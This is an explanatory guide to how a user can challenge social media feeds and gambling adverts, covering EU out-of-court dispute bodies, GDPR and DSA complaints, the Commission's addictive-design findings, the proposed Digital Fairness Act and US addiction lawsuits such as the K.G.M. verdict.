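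The argument has some basis in the text, and the bodies accept it for things like spreading malware or running several accounts to inflate engagement. But people usually impersonate someone by using a name, a picture and posts, which are all information they provided. If a platform suspends a user after five strikes for five posts, it has acted on the posts, even if it calls the pattern "behavior". The bodies estimate that this argument has excluded thousands of cases.

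Platforms also refuse cases after the restriction has ended. In one example, a user posted about a candidate on 25 November, before an election on 1 December. The platform removed the post the next day and restored it on 3 December. It then told the dispute settlement body that no dispute remained, although the post had been down for most of the week before the election, when it mattered.

Privacy is a more reasonable concern. To judge a comment, reviewers may need the rest of the conversation, which contains other people's personal data, and platforms say they are unsure whether the GDPR lets them share it. The bodies answer that the duty to cooperate under the DSA provides a legal basis. YouTube sent Appeals Centre Europe no content in the period to August 2025, so the body could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU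 content disputes*. A YouTube spokesperson said the body lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, The Sun (Malaysia) reported. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube has begun to send content, which suggests that they could solve the privacy problem.

There are also practical difficulties. Freshfields points out that each body has its own procedure and that platforms receive complaints in different formats and languages. Eder and colleagues add that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision through their own systems. These problems should shrink as the bodies and platforms agree on standard forms and case numbers.

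Platforms have little reason to find the content quickly, though. After a default decision they must pay the body's fee, but they can ignore the decision as easily as any other. Finding the content takes staff time and may lead to a reasoned ruling against them, which is harder to dismiss.

The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (November 2026), prepared by outside researchers, concluded that the system works but needs clearer rules and better cooperation. It examined problems such as which decisions users can dispute, how platforms share information, and whether platforms carry out the results. It did not assess whether any particular platform was breaking the law.

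### Who checks the figures

Most of these statistics come from the dispute settlement bodies, and User Rights staff co-wrote the comparison of the bodies' reports. In *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026), the chief executive of Appeals Centre Europe, considers Article 21 to be largely working as intended for harmful content that platforms leave up, but he acknowledges that most of the content in the campaign groups' disputes is still online. The procedure worked in the sense that reviewers examined those posts, but it achieved little for the people who complained.

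The bodies also earn fees from disputes and compete for users, so a reputation for ruling against platforms could bring in more work. Appeals Centre Europe could instead be suspected of favoring platforms, because it started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board (Tech Policy Press, 2025). The published success rates cannot show whether either suspicion is justified. To find out, an outside expert would have to review a sample of the same cases without knowing how the body had decided them.

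Anyone can check the bodies' numbers against those of the platforms, which must publish how many disputes they faced, how these ended and what share of the decisions they carried out. National authorities must also report on the bodies every two years. The European Commission has given a lower success rate for users than either body, 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. That figure covers a different period and mix of cases, so it does not show that the bodies exaggerate.

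### Whether a complaint about influence can come here

Jonas faces the same obstacle here as in the platform's internal procedure, because the platform has made no moderation decision about him. Since March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe has accepted disputes about demotion, but only from the person whose content or account the platform restricted.

Many people misjudge this boundary. User Rights received 8,749 cases in 2025 and declared 4,281 inadmissible. About half of those, roughly 2,100 cases or nearly a quarter of all it received, were rejected because they fell outside Article 21. Appeals Centre Europe found almost half of its disputes ineligible, but its total also includes incomplete forms and subjects it does not cover, so the two figures are not comparable.

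Jonas can ask an independent dispute body to review the platform's refusal to remove a particular clip or advert he has reported. Appeals Centre Europe checks only whether content breaks the platform's rules, not whether it is illegal. For the unlicensed bookmaker's advert, he could therefore try the new Irish service from Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which has taken disputes about illegal content since 8 September. If the platform never answered his report, the dispute bodies would argue that its silence counts as a decision to leave the advert up, but they have had to ask regulators to confirm this.

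It helps to keep the link to the clip or advert. If a platform leaves content up but fails to supply it for review, Appeals Centre Europe can use the user's link to review it anyway. This may help explain why only about a third of its decisions on content left up were default decisions, compared with about two-thirds when the platform had removed the content.

His chances would depend on which rule he cited. In disputes about restricted goods and services, probably the category closest to gambling, the reviewers sided with the platform in all 19 cases about content it had left up. They overturned the platform's decision in 15 of 30 disputes about paid content and advertising. Both samples are small, but he would probably do better to start with the adverts.

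A consumer group could submit several hundred betting clips at once. The three campaign groups used their disputes to document patterns of hate speech, and Appeals Centre Europe passed examples to the European Commission and national regulators for their report on systemic risks. However, the Centre decides each dispute separately and does not comment generally on a platform's policies. If every clip complied with the rules, the group would lose every dispute, even if the clips together had led people to bet more.

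### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created its own reviewer, the Oversight Board, before the DSA existed. The board began work in 2020, and Meta funds it through a trust. Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads around the world can apply to it once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases.

The Board chooses a few disputes that raise difficult questions or affect many people. In 2023 it received almost 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, about one for every 7,500 appeals. A user who wants a post back is therefore far more likely to get a ruling from a dispute settlement body, although a ruling from the Board carries more weight.

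Meta has promised to follow the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts and accounts unless doing so would break the law. It must respond to the Board's wider recommendations but can reject them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that in September 2026 the Board told Meta to remove deepfake videos of a local politician in Scotland and of a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations.

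The Board has recently turned to account bans, a subject on which Meta gives the dispute settlement bodies little. In June 2026 it said one ban raised "serious questions" about due process (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). On 2 December it took another case, about an Instagram account with fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026). A recommendation on how Meta explains its bans could help thousands of people whose appeals the Board will never hear.

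Meta's Oversight Board has dealt with ranking only as it affects particular posts and accounts. In December 2023, in two cases about videos from the war between Israel and Hamas, it objected to Meta's decision to exclude the videos from recommendations after restoring them. The objection protected the people who posted the videos and those who might have wanted to see them. It did not address viewers who thought they were seeing too much of something.

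The Board came closer to Jonas's question in 2021, when it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. It asked Facebook how the news feed and other features had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, and whether the company had studied those design choices in connection with the attack on the US Capitol. Facebook declined to answer, and the Board could only recommend that the company investigate the matter itself.

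## Complaining to a regulator

Regulators can demand the kind of answers that Facebook refused to give its Oversight Board, and they can fine companies that break the law. Jonas can complain to two kinds of regulator, free of charge and without a lawyer. Data protection authorities handle complaints about how companies use his data, and Digital Services Coordinators handle complaints about platforms' duties under the DSA. A data protection complaint gives him stronger rights to an answer, but the DSA is closer to what bothers him because it requires the largest platforms to consider whether their feeds harm people.

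### Complaints about personal data

Article 77 of the GDPR lets people complain to the authority where they live, where they work or where the alleged violation took place. Jonas will do best with a specific failure he can document, because the authority will have little to investigate if he writes only that the bookmaker manipulates him. For example, if he objected to the bookmaker's marketing on 3 November and received a free-bet offer on 4 December, he can send the authority both messages and ask it to order the bookmaker to stop.

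The authority must investigate as far as is appropriate and tell the complainant about the progress and outcome. It can reject complaints that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. In January 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian man who had sent 77 complaints in about 20 months. It held that the number alone did not make them excessive and that the authority had to show he intended to abuse the procedure.

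When a platform has its EU headquarters in another country, that country's authority normally leads the investigation. Ireland's Data Protection Commission does this for TikTok, Meta, Google and X. Jonas still deals with the authority in his own country, which also issues the rejection if his complaint fails, so he can challenge it in a court at home.

Under Article 78 of the GDPR, complainants can challenge an authority's binding decision in court, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that judges must review such decisions fully. They can also sue if the authority does not handle their complaint or does not update them within three months, though a progress report is enough to meet that deadline. They cannot insist on a fine. In 2024 the Court ruled that an authority need not act against a violation if the company has already fixed the problem.

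A decision can take years. Sweden's authority took more than four years to fine Spotify after noyb complained in January 2019, and the Dutch authority took almost six to fine Netflix. In the Swedish case, noyb first had to sue the authority for failing to decide.

Individual complaints can change how a company treats all its users. In May 2018 the privacy group noyb complained on behalf of users that Facebook and Instagram made people accept behavioral advertising as part of their contract. The Irish data protection authority was prepared to allow this, but the European Data Protection Board overruled it. In January 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €390 million, none of which went to the users, and Meta had to find another legal basis for its adverts across the EU.

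The Irish data protection authority received about 11,000 new cases from individuals in 2024. According to noyb, only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. More people than that probably got what they wanted, since an authority can also settle a case or order a company to hand over data. From April 2027, new EU rules will limit most cross-border investigations to 12 to 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex ones.

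### Complaints under the DSA

Article 53 of the DSA lets users complain about a suspected violation to the coordinator in their own country, either directly or through an organisation. The coordinator assesses the complaint and, where appropriate, passes it to the country where the platform is based. According to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, both sides have the right to be heard and to be told about the complaint's status, in accordance with national law.

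Many of the biggest platforms are based in Ireland, where Coimisiún na Meán's *Digital Services Act complaints process* describes how the regulator handles complaints. Staff first check that the user is in the EU, the company is based in Ireland and the complaint concerns a possible violation of the Act. They then work out who is responsible. Staff send complaints about Articles 33 to 42, which contain the extra duties of the largest platforms, to the European Commission and must tell the complainant that they have done so.

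When staff keep a complaint, they usually ask the complainant for more information or send the company a copy with questions. They can then order the company to comply, open an investigation, dismiss the complaint or pass it to the supervision team as background. Before acting, they tell both sides what they propose. They also tell the complainant that the company may respond, but do not specifically mention that the complainant may too, which is odd because Article 53 gives both sides the right to be heard. Finally, they send both sides a written decision.

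If Jonas's app keeps switching him back to the profiled feed, he can complain under Articles 25 and 27, and the Irish regulator can deal with it. A complaint that the platform has not reduced the harm its feed does falls under Articles 34 and 35, so it goes to the Commission. Article 53 does not oblige the Commission to answer him. EDRi's complaint about YouTube relies on articles from both groups.

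| | GDPR complaint | DSA complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Where to send it | Authority where the person lives or works, or where the violation took place | Coordinator in the user's own country |
| Who handles a large platform | Usually the authority where the platform has its EU headquarters | Coordinator where the platform is based, or the Commission |
| What the person must hear | Progress and outcome | Status, as national law provides |
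| Time limit | News within three months | None in Article 53 |
| If nothing happens | The person can sue the authority under Article 78 | Article 53 offers no court action, so it depends on national law |

Complaints under the DSA are increasing quickly. Bundesnetzagentur's *Activity report 2025* (2026) counts 2,033 complaints to the German coordinator, part of the country's network regulator. This was almost 150% more than in 2024, according to heise online's *DSA Report*. Dutch complaints rose from 256 to 727, according to MLex's *Dutch regulator reports threefold jump in digital services complaints in 2025*. Most German complaints were about poor explanations of moderation decisions and awkward systems for reporting illegal content (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026), so a complaint about a feed would be unusual.

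The German coordinator sent 255 complaints to other EU countries, 237 of them to Ireland, and one to the Commission. Denmark received far fewer complaints but passed on about four in five, compared with one in eight for Germany. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Annual activity report* lists 156 complaints in 2025, of which 119 went to Ireland and five to Germany or the Netherlands. Part of the gap may come from what people complained about, but a user's chance of reaching the responsible regulator may also depend on where they live.

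No complaint led the Danish agency to open a formal investigation that year. The German coordinator opened 26 proceedings, none of which produced a fine. From this, PPC Land calculated in *Germany's DSA enforcer* that 1.3% of complaints led to proceedings. The figure is rough, because one proceeding can cover many complaints and a coordinator can act without receiving any. It also doesn't show what Ireland did with the 237 complaints from Germany.

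Jonas could also complain to his country's gambling regulator about the unlicensed bookmaker's advert. National authorities can order online services to act against illegal content, and the DSA requires the services to report back on whether they did. Germany's joint gambling authority sent the coordinator four such orders in 2025, but only one came with information about what the service had done.

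### The duty to reduce a feed's harm

Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services. These risks include serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing. The platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include changing the interface or the recommender system.

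Platforms carry out these assessments themselves and can be vague. Isola found that TikTok's assessment for 2025 gives a single set of ratings to a whole group of risks, including extended use, repeated exposure to similar videos and comparing oneself with others. TikTok rated their severity medium-high, their probability "likely", and the risk remaining after its safeguards medium. A reader cannot tell how much repetition contributed to these ratings. TikTok also did not say how much repetition it tolerates, only that it adjusts its tolerance "based on the latest information".

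### The Commission's three preliminary findings

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke these rules, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. In its view, constantly rewarding users with new videos can put them into "autopilot mode". Investigators used TikTok's risk reports and internal data, scientific research and interviews with experts. They concluded that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors use it at night. They also concluded that users could easily dismiss its screen-time reminders.

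The Commission wants TikTok to gradually disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

The European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta on 10 July over the same four features. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) describes similar failings, namely that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks to users' wellbeing and that its safeguards did not effectively reduce them. The Commission wants Meta to turn infinite scroll and autoplay off by default, add breaks that actually interrupt long sessions, and make the recommender rely less on engagement.

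The 6 November finding on TikTok's "rabbit hole" effect goes further because it concerns how the feed selects videos. Martin reported that, according to officials, EU regulators had never before directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social network. The regulators did not need the exact algorithm because the videos and internal documents were enough evidence. They kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them, which also makes the work hard for outsiders to check.

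The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, not on implicit signals such as viewing time. In the earlier example, Jonas's betting clip scored 1.00 and ranked above a cooking clip that scored 0.85. If the score left out the estimate that he would watch to the end but still counted likes and shares, the cooking clip would come first again, with 0.45 to the betting clip's 0.30.

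TikTok responded that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (quoted in Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*). The investigators' finding that "not interested" stops working after a while directly challenges the claim about user control.

The Commission has not made a final decision in any of the three cases. In its case against X, about 17 months passed between the preliminary finding and the fine. At that pace, the decisions would come around July 2027, December 2027 and April 2028, and the companies could then appeal. They could also offer binding commitments, as TikTok did over its advert archive. Such commitments may bring changes sooner but leave the legal questions undecided.

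### What a decision would mean for Jonas

If the findings stand, Jonas may eventually find autoplay switched off in the app, whether or not he complained. But he is not a party to these cases, so the Commission will not decide whether the feed made him bet more, and he will not receive any of the fine.

The changes may also not cover betting clips. The rabbit-hole case focuses on videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. A general limit on repetition would help Jonas, but TikTok might propose a filter that covers only those subjects. If he complains anyway, he should include his monthly counts of betting clips. One person's counts are weak evidence, but similar counts from hundreds of users could give investigators a reason to look at gambling.

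### Whether the law is clear enough

Julian Morgan argues in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that courts may reject the findings against Meta and TikTok. Public authorities can penalize a company only if the rules make clear what it must do. The DSA does not define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay, so a platform can argue that it could not have foreseen a duty to turn autoplay off. The Commission could have published guidelines on this risk first, as it did on protecting minors. Morgan accepts that addictive design does serious harm, but sees the findings mainly as a first step in a negotiation.

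The law itself offers a partial answer. Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), published before the Meta finding, points out that Article 34 explicitly covers wellbeing. The DSA's introductory notes also mention interfaces that may stimulate behavioral addictions. TikTok acknowledged in its own assessment that recommendations may prolong use and that repeated viewing may do harm, so it can hardly argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

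The Commission therefore has a stronger case when it criticises a platform's assessment than when it demands a particular fix. A court could agree that TikTok underestimated the risk and still let it choose a different remedy, if that remedy works.

Baranowska and Malgieri accept that the DSA leaves "wellbeing" undefined and propose a test. A regulator would look at how a platform captures attention, measured by time spent and exposure to content, and then at whether this harms people's autonomy, health or social participation. The test would not require anyone to diagnose an addiction. Harm to autonomy would include purchases that people would not otherwise have made, which could cover Jonas's extra bets. The Commission has not adopted this test. Dittmer, who works for Amnesty International, instead wants binding design standards that companies would have to prove they meet.

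### Super-complaints in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to run their own complaints procedures. People can also report a platform to the regulator, Ofcom, which uses these reports to spot wider problems but does not rule on individual complaints.

Since 31 December 2025, certain organisations have been able to send Ofcom a "super-complaint" about a platform's features or conduct. They must represent users or the public, be independent of the platforms and have relevant expertise. They also need evidence of significant harm, a serious effect on free speech or another significant adverse impact. A complaint about only one service must also be particularly important or affect a particularly large number of people. Ofcom normally has 30 days to decide whether a complaint is eligible and another 90 to publish its response.

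A gambling charity could use this procedure to present evidence from thousands of people like Jonas and get a public answer in about four months. But Ofcom would not have to open an investigation, and it might reply that it can do little about legal betting clips because the Act's main safety duties towards adults concern illegal content.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The Act would cover businesses that deal with consumers, online and offline, including the bookmaker and apps too small to fall under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA.

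Article 17 of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let users turn off features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for daily use. Failing to do so would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, which would make existing consumer remedies available, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). A company could therefore break the law by manipulating a user into another hour of scrolling, even if the user bought nothing.

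The rules on influencers might help him most. People paid to promote a bookmaker would have to label each post "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and the bookmaker would have to make sure they did. The rules would cover paid clips of people celebrating their winnings, which fall outside the DSA's definition of an advert.

The proposal does less about targeting. The option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment included a ban on all personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 covers only minors and the use of sensitive data such as health information. It would not stop a bookmaker from targeting adults who seem likely to bet impulsively, although the GDPR or the general ban on unfair practices still might.

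The Commission also considered having attention-maximising features off by default, but rejected this partly because it could disrupt business models. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticises the Commission's choice on behalf of EDRi and fears that people will give up on confusing settings, as they do with cookie banners. Her concern is well founded, because many YouTube users in Liu and colleagues' survey had never noticed the "Not interested" button.

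*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on protecting children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. TikTok and Meta may argue that the Commission would not need new rules if the DSA already banned such design. The Commission can reply that the new rules would reach far more companies and spell out what they must do.

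The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act and may change it considerably. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, so even if they agreed on a text in 2027, Jonas could not rely on it before 2028.

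## Going to court

Regulators will not decide whether the feed made Jonas bet more, but a court can if his claim depends on the answer. In the EU, he first has to identify a law the company broke, because influencing someone is not unlawful in itself. Claimants in the United States have instead sued platforms for designing addictive products, and in March 2026 a jury found that two companies had harmed a young woman.

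### What to ask an EU court for

Article 79 of the GDPR lets people sue a company directly, in the country where it is established or the country where they live. Jonas could ask a court to make the bookmaker honour his objection to marketing. He would have to prove the breach, but not that it harmed him.

An order against future breaches is less certain. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a German bank whose employee had sent a job applicant's message to the wrong person. The Court held that the GDPR itself gives no right to an order preventing a repeat, though national law may.

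Article 82 of the GDPR covers compensation. The leading case involved an algorithm that Austria's postal service used to infer people's political leanings. One man, offended by the party it had linked him to, claimed €1,000 for his distress. In May 2023 the Court of Justice held that a claimant must prove a breach, actual harm and a causal link between them. Non-material harm such as distress counts, and it does not have to be serious.

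Later rulings accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse, or a temporary loss of control over data, can count as harm. The company must pay unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. The compensation may only make up for the harm, not punish the company.

Damages vary widely. In November 2024, after strangers had harvested Facebook users' data, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for users' loss of control of their data alone. The Leipzig Regional Court awarded one user €5,000 in July 2025 because Meta had tracked him on other websites and apps, but other German courts have dismissed similar claims.

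Article 54 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation for loss caused by a breach of the act. National law largely determines which kinds of harm count and how to prove them.

| Claim | Breach | Harm | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop (GDPR Article 79 and national law) | Must be proved; national law may also require a risk of repetition | Not required | Not required |
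| Compensation under GDPR Article 82 | Must be proved | Financial loss or non-material harm | From the breach to the harm |
| Compensation under DSA Article 54 | Must be proved | Depends partly on national law | From the breach to the harm |

Jonas has to show that the breach itself caused his harm. If the platform's profiling was lawful, he cannot claim under Article 82, however strongly the feed affected him. If the bookmaker sent him a free-bet offer a month after he objected to marketing, and he lost €200 that evening, the breach would be easy to prove. But if he usually loses €60 on a Saturday, the offer accounts for at most €140 of the loss, and some of that could be bad luck.

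To sue over the feed itself, Jonas would have to rely on the DSA's systemic-risk duties, but lawyers disagree about whether individuals can claim compensation for a breach of them. A final Commission decision against TikTok would help, because the DSA does not allow national courts to contradict it. He would still have to prove that the breach caused his losses.

### Suing as a group

Article 80 of the GDPR and Article 86 of the DSA let people authorise a non-profit organisation to act for them. The DSA also requires platforms to prioritise internal complaints from these organisations. EU countries may let organisations enforce the GDPR without anyone's authorisation, but the clause that allows this does not mention compensation.

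The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved consumer organisations sue over breaches of both laws. An organisation seeking a court order to stop a breach does not have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was at fault. It can also claim compensation, and the court can order the company to disclose evidence. Each country decides whether consumers have to join a compensation claim or are included unless they opt out.

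Since 2020, Dutch law has let non-profit foundations bring mass claims for damages on behalf of everyone in the country whom a company has affected, except those who opt out. Commercial funders often pay the costs in return for a share of the proceeds. Three foundations have sued TikTok in Amsterdam over its use of children's data. In October 2023 the district court refused to let them claim non-material damages for the whole group, because that harm depends on each child's circumstances.

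The same difficulty would affect a mass claim about influence. A company may unlawfully profile a million users in the same way, but some will have bet more because of it and others will have ignored the clips. Collective actions are therefore better suited to stopping a practice, as Bits of Freedom did with Meta's feed settings, than to compensating people for its effects on their behavior.

Several European cases nevertheless concern addictive or harmful design:

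- In November 2024 seven French families sued TikTok in Créteil, alleging that its algorithm had shown their teenagers content promoting suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Two of the teenagers had taken their own lives.
- In February 2025 SOMI, one of the Dutch foundations, brought collective actions against TikTok and X in Berlin, partly over manipulative design.
- In 2025 an Italian parents' association and a group of families asked a Milan court to order Meta and TikTok to check ages properly and remove manipulative features. The first hearing was scheduled for February 2026.

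### The product-design theory

The American cases have gone further. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects online companies from liability for what their users post, so claimants' lawyers blame the design of the apps. They argue that infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications make the apps addictive whatever the user watches, and that the companies negligently designed them this way and failed to warn people.

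Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles oversees many of the social media addiction cases in the California courts, and a federal judge in Oakland oversees cases from across the country. Both courts try a few test cases first, which helps the two sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) reported that Kuhl had planned nine individual trials.

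A woman known as K.G.M. brought the first case. Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led her to watch content, so any harm came from the content. Judge Kuhl rejected this argument in *P.F., et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al* (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). A feature that drives someone to keep watching can itself cause harm, even if what they watch is also harmful. Section 230 does not protect a company merely because the harm would not have happened without other people's posts.

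Meta also relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and on the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*. It argued that organising a feed is an editorial choice, like a publisher's. Kuhl replied that endless scrolling affects how people use the app regardless of what is in the feed, so it is unlike choosing the contents of an anthology.

Other judges have ruled differently on which design claims can proceed. In *Order granting and denying in part* (2023), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California criticised both sides' "all or nothing" approach and examined the features individually. She allowed design claims about features such as parental controls, but held that Section 230 blocked those about infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms. Infinite scroll was central to K.G.M.'s case, so the choice of court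 could decide whether a claim like hers reached a jury.

Separating design from content is somewhat artificial, since a feed's design keeps people scrolling only if there is content to see. The separation would also fit Jonas's complaint poorly. He objects to what the feed selects, but a jury applying this theory would have to ignore that his clips were about betting.

### The evidence about K.G.M.

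K.G.M. needed evidence that such features can harm people and that they had harmed her. The companies tried to exclude her side's experts, arguing that their opinions were unreliable and relied on the effects of content (*JCCP Sargon Ruling*, 2025). Kuhl let ten experts testify and excluded one.

Losing the experts could have ended the case. Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users’ Authority to Testify on Distress* reported that Kuhl asked at a hearing about litigation over the cholesterol drug Lipitor. A court there had excluded the general evidence on causation and held that patients could not testify that the drug had caused their diabetes, and the manufacturer won without a trial.

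K.G.M. told the jury she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. She had testified before the trial that autoplay contributed to her addiction, and social media to her anxiety and depression. Her mother testified that she would never have given K.G.M. a phone if she had known of the dangers.

Meta and YouTube raised serious defenses (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube's data showed that she had watched its endless short-video feed for an average of about one minute a day since the feed launched. Both companies also pointed to tools that let users monitor and limit their use.

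After a trial of about a month and more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found both companies liable on 25 March 2026. According to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026), the jurors found that YouTube was negligent in its design or operation, and that this was a "substantial factor" in causing harm to K.G.M. They also found that YouTube should have known the design was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise this. They found that a reasonable company would have warned users, and that YouTube's failure to do so was also a substantial factor in the harm.

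In California, a substantial factor must be more than trivial but does not have to be the only cause. Instagram could therefore be a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm even if her home life also contributed. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% ($4.2 million) and YouTube for 30% ($1.8 million). An EU court could not have awarded the punitive damages under the GDPR.

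Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently disagreed with the other ten. The verdict concerns one named person and was based on far more evidence than most complainants could gather. It is much weaker evidence about other users, because the jury never examined their histories.

### From a group to one person

Even good research on average effects leaves room for doubt about an individual. Suppose 10% of teenagers who rarely use social media become depressed, compared with 15% of heavy users who are otherwise similar. Of every 15 depressed heavy users, about 10 would have become depressed anyway:

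(15 − 10) / 15 ≈ 33%

In this invented example, heavy use does cause depression, but it probably did not cause the depression of a randomly chosen heavy user who is depressed. The group figures alone would put the probability above 50% only if heavy use more than doubled the risk. Personal evidence can change the estimate, for instance if the symptoms started soon after the use did and eased during a long break. The calculation also leaves out people whose existing depression got worse, though that can also count as harm.

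A claimant has to reveal a lot of private information to provide such evidence. In April 2026 a Los Angeles judge allowed sensitive evidence about other possible causes, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). Jonas could expect questions about his debts, his health and his betting before he joined the platform. His 28-day experiment would not help much because it measured viewing time, not betting.

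### Appeals and settlements since the verdict

On 9 June Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside. She found substantial evidence that the apps' design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content", as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reported. Both companies appealed in July (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). An appeals court could overturn the verdict on legal grounds even if no one disproves the jury's findings about K.G.M.

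Courts have let other cases proceed. In April the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not block the state's lawsuit over Instagram's design. CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026) reports that it was the first state high court to consider the question. In August the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals in the federal litigation as premature, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not protect companies from being sued (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). More than 3,000 lawsuits can go ahead, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026), but the ruling did not decide whether the design theory is correct.

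In the second Los Angeles case, two teenagers alleged that social media had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Meta settled on 30 October during jury selection (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap, the last defendant, settled three days later (CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026)). Settling may suit the teenagers better than years of appeals, but it means no jury will decide whether the apps harmed them.

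The largest sums have gone to governments. In March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for harming children's mental health and safety. In August Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion, ending a federal trial in Oakland in its second week, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) describes the sum as a maximum. It is about a month of Meta's revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025. A separate $25 billion ruling in New Mexico in October concerned lies about data privacy, not addiction.

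The settlement with the states requires Meta to introduce a hard daily time limit for children, pauses during use, and limits on features such as "like" counts. Meta must also stop sending children push notifications during school hours. The Associated Press reported that the reforms are tied to similar action by TikTok and YouTube. None of these changes would directly help an adult such as Jonas.

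### Free expression and personal choice

Critics of the rulings worry about smaller services. EFF, a US digital rights group, argues that the Ninth Circuit has left every website that hosts other people's speech to pay for lawsuits that Section 230 would eventually defeat. Some would remove lawful posts or shut down to avoid the cost. Goldman argues in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* that the Massachusetts ruling severely limits, or perhaps eliminates, the law's protection in that state.

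A small forum could go bankrupt before it won its case, but Meta could not plausibly claim the same. The objection is also stronger against the change Jonas wants most than against the ones the American claimants emphasised, because an order to recommend fewer betting clips would reduce the audience for lawful speech, while turning off autoplay removes nobody's posts.

The companies' argument about personal choice is also stronger against Jonas. Meta noted that K.G.M. had used Instagram because she liked the content. Kuhl answered that her reason for starting might be relevant, but other evidence concerned what kept her using it. K.G.M. was a child at the time, and the verdict form specifically covered danger to minors. Jonas is an adult who knows that gambling is risky. A court might find that the clips contributed to his losses, but it could still hold him partly or wholly responsible.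 The former gambler who sued Sky Betting & Gaming in England lost on appeal despite his vulnerability.

### What a lawsuit costs

K.G.M. sued in 2023 and was still facing appeals three years later. Her lawyers were preparing many similar cases, and they could question Mark Zuckerberg in court. American claimants can also demand internal documents before trial. This power is narrower in most EU countries, so Jonas would rely more on his data requests and on whatever regulators publish.

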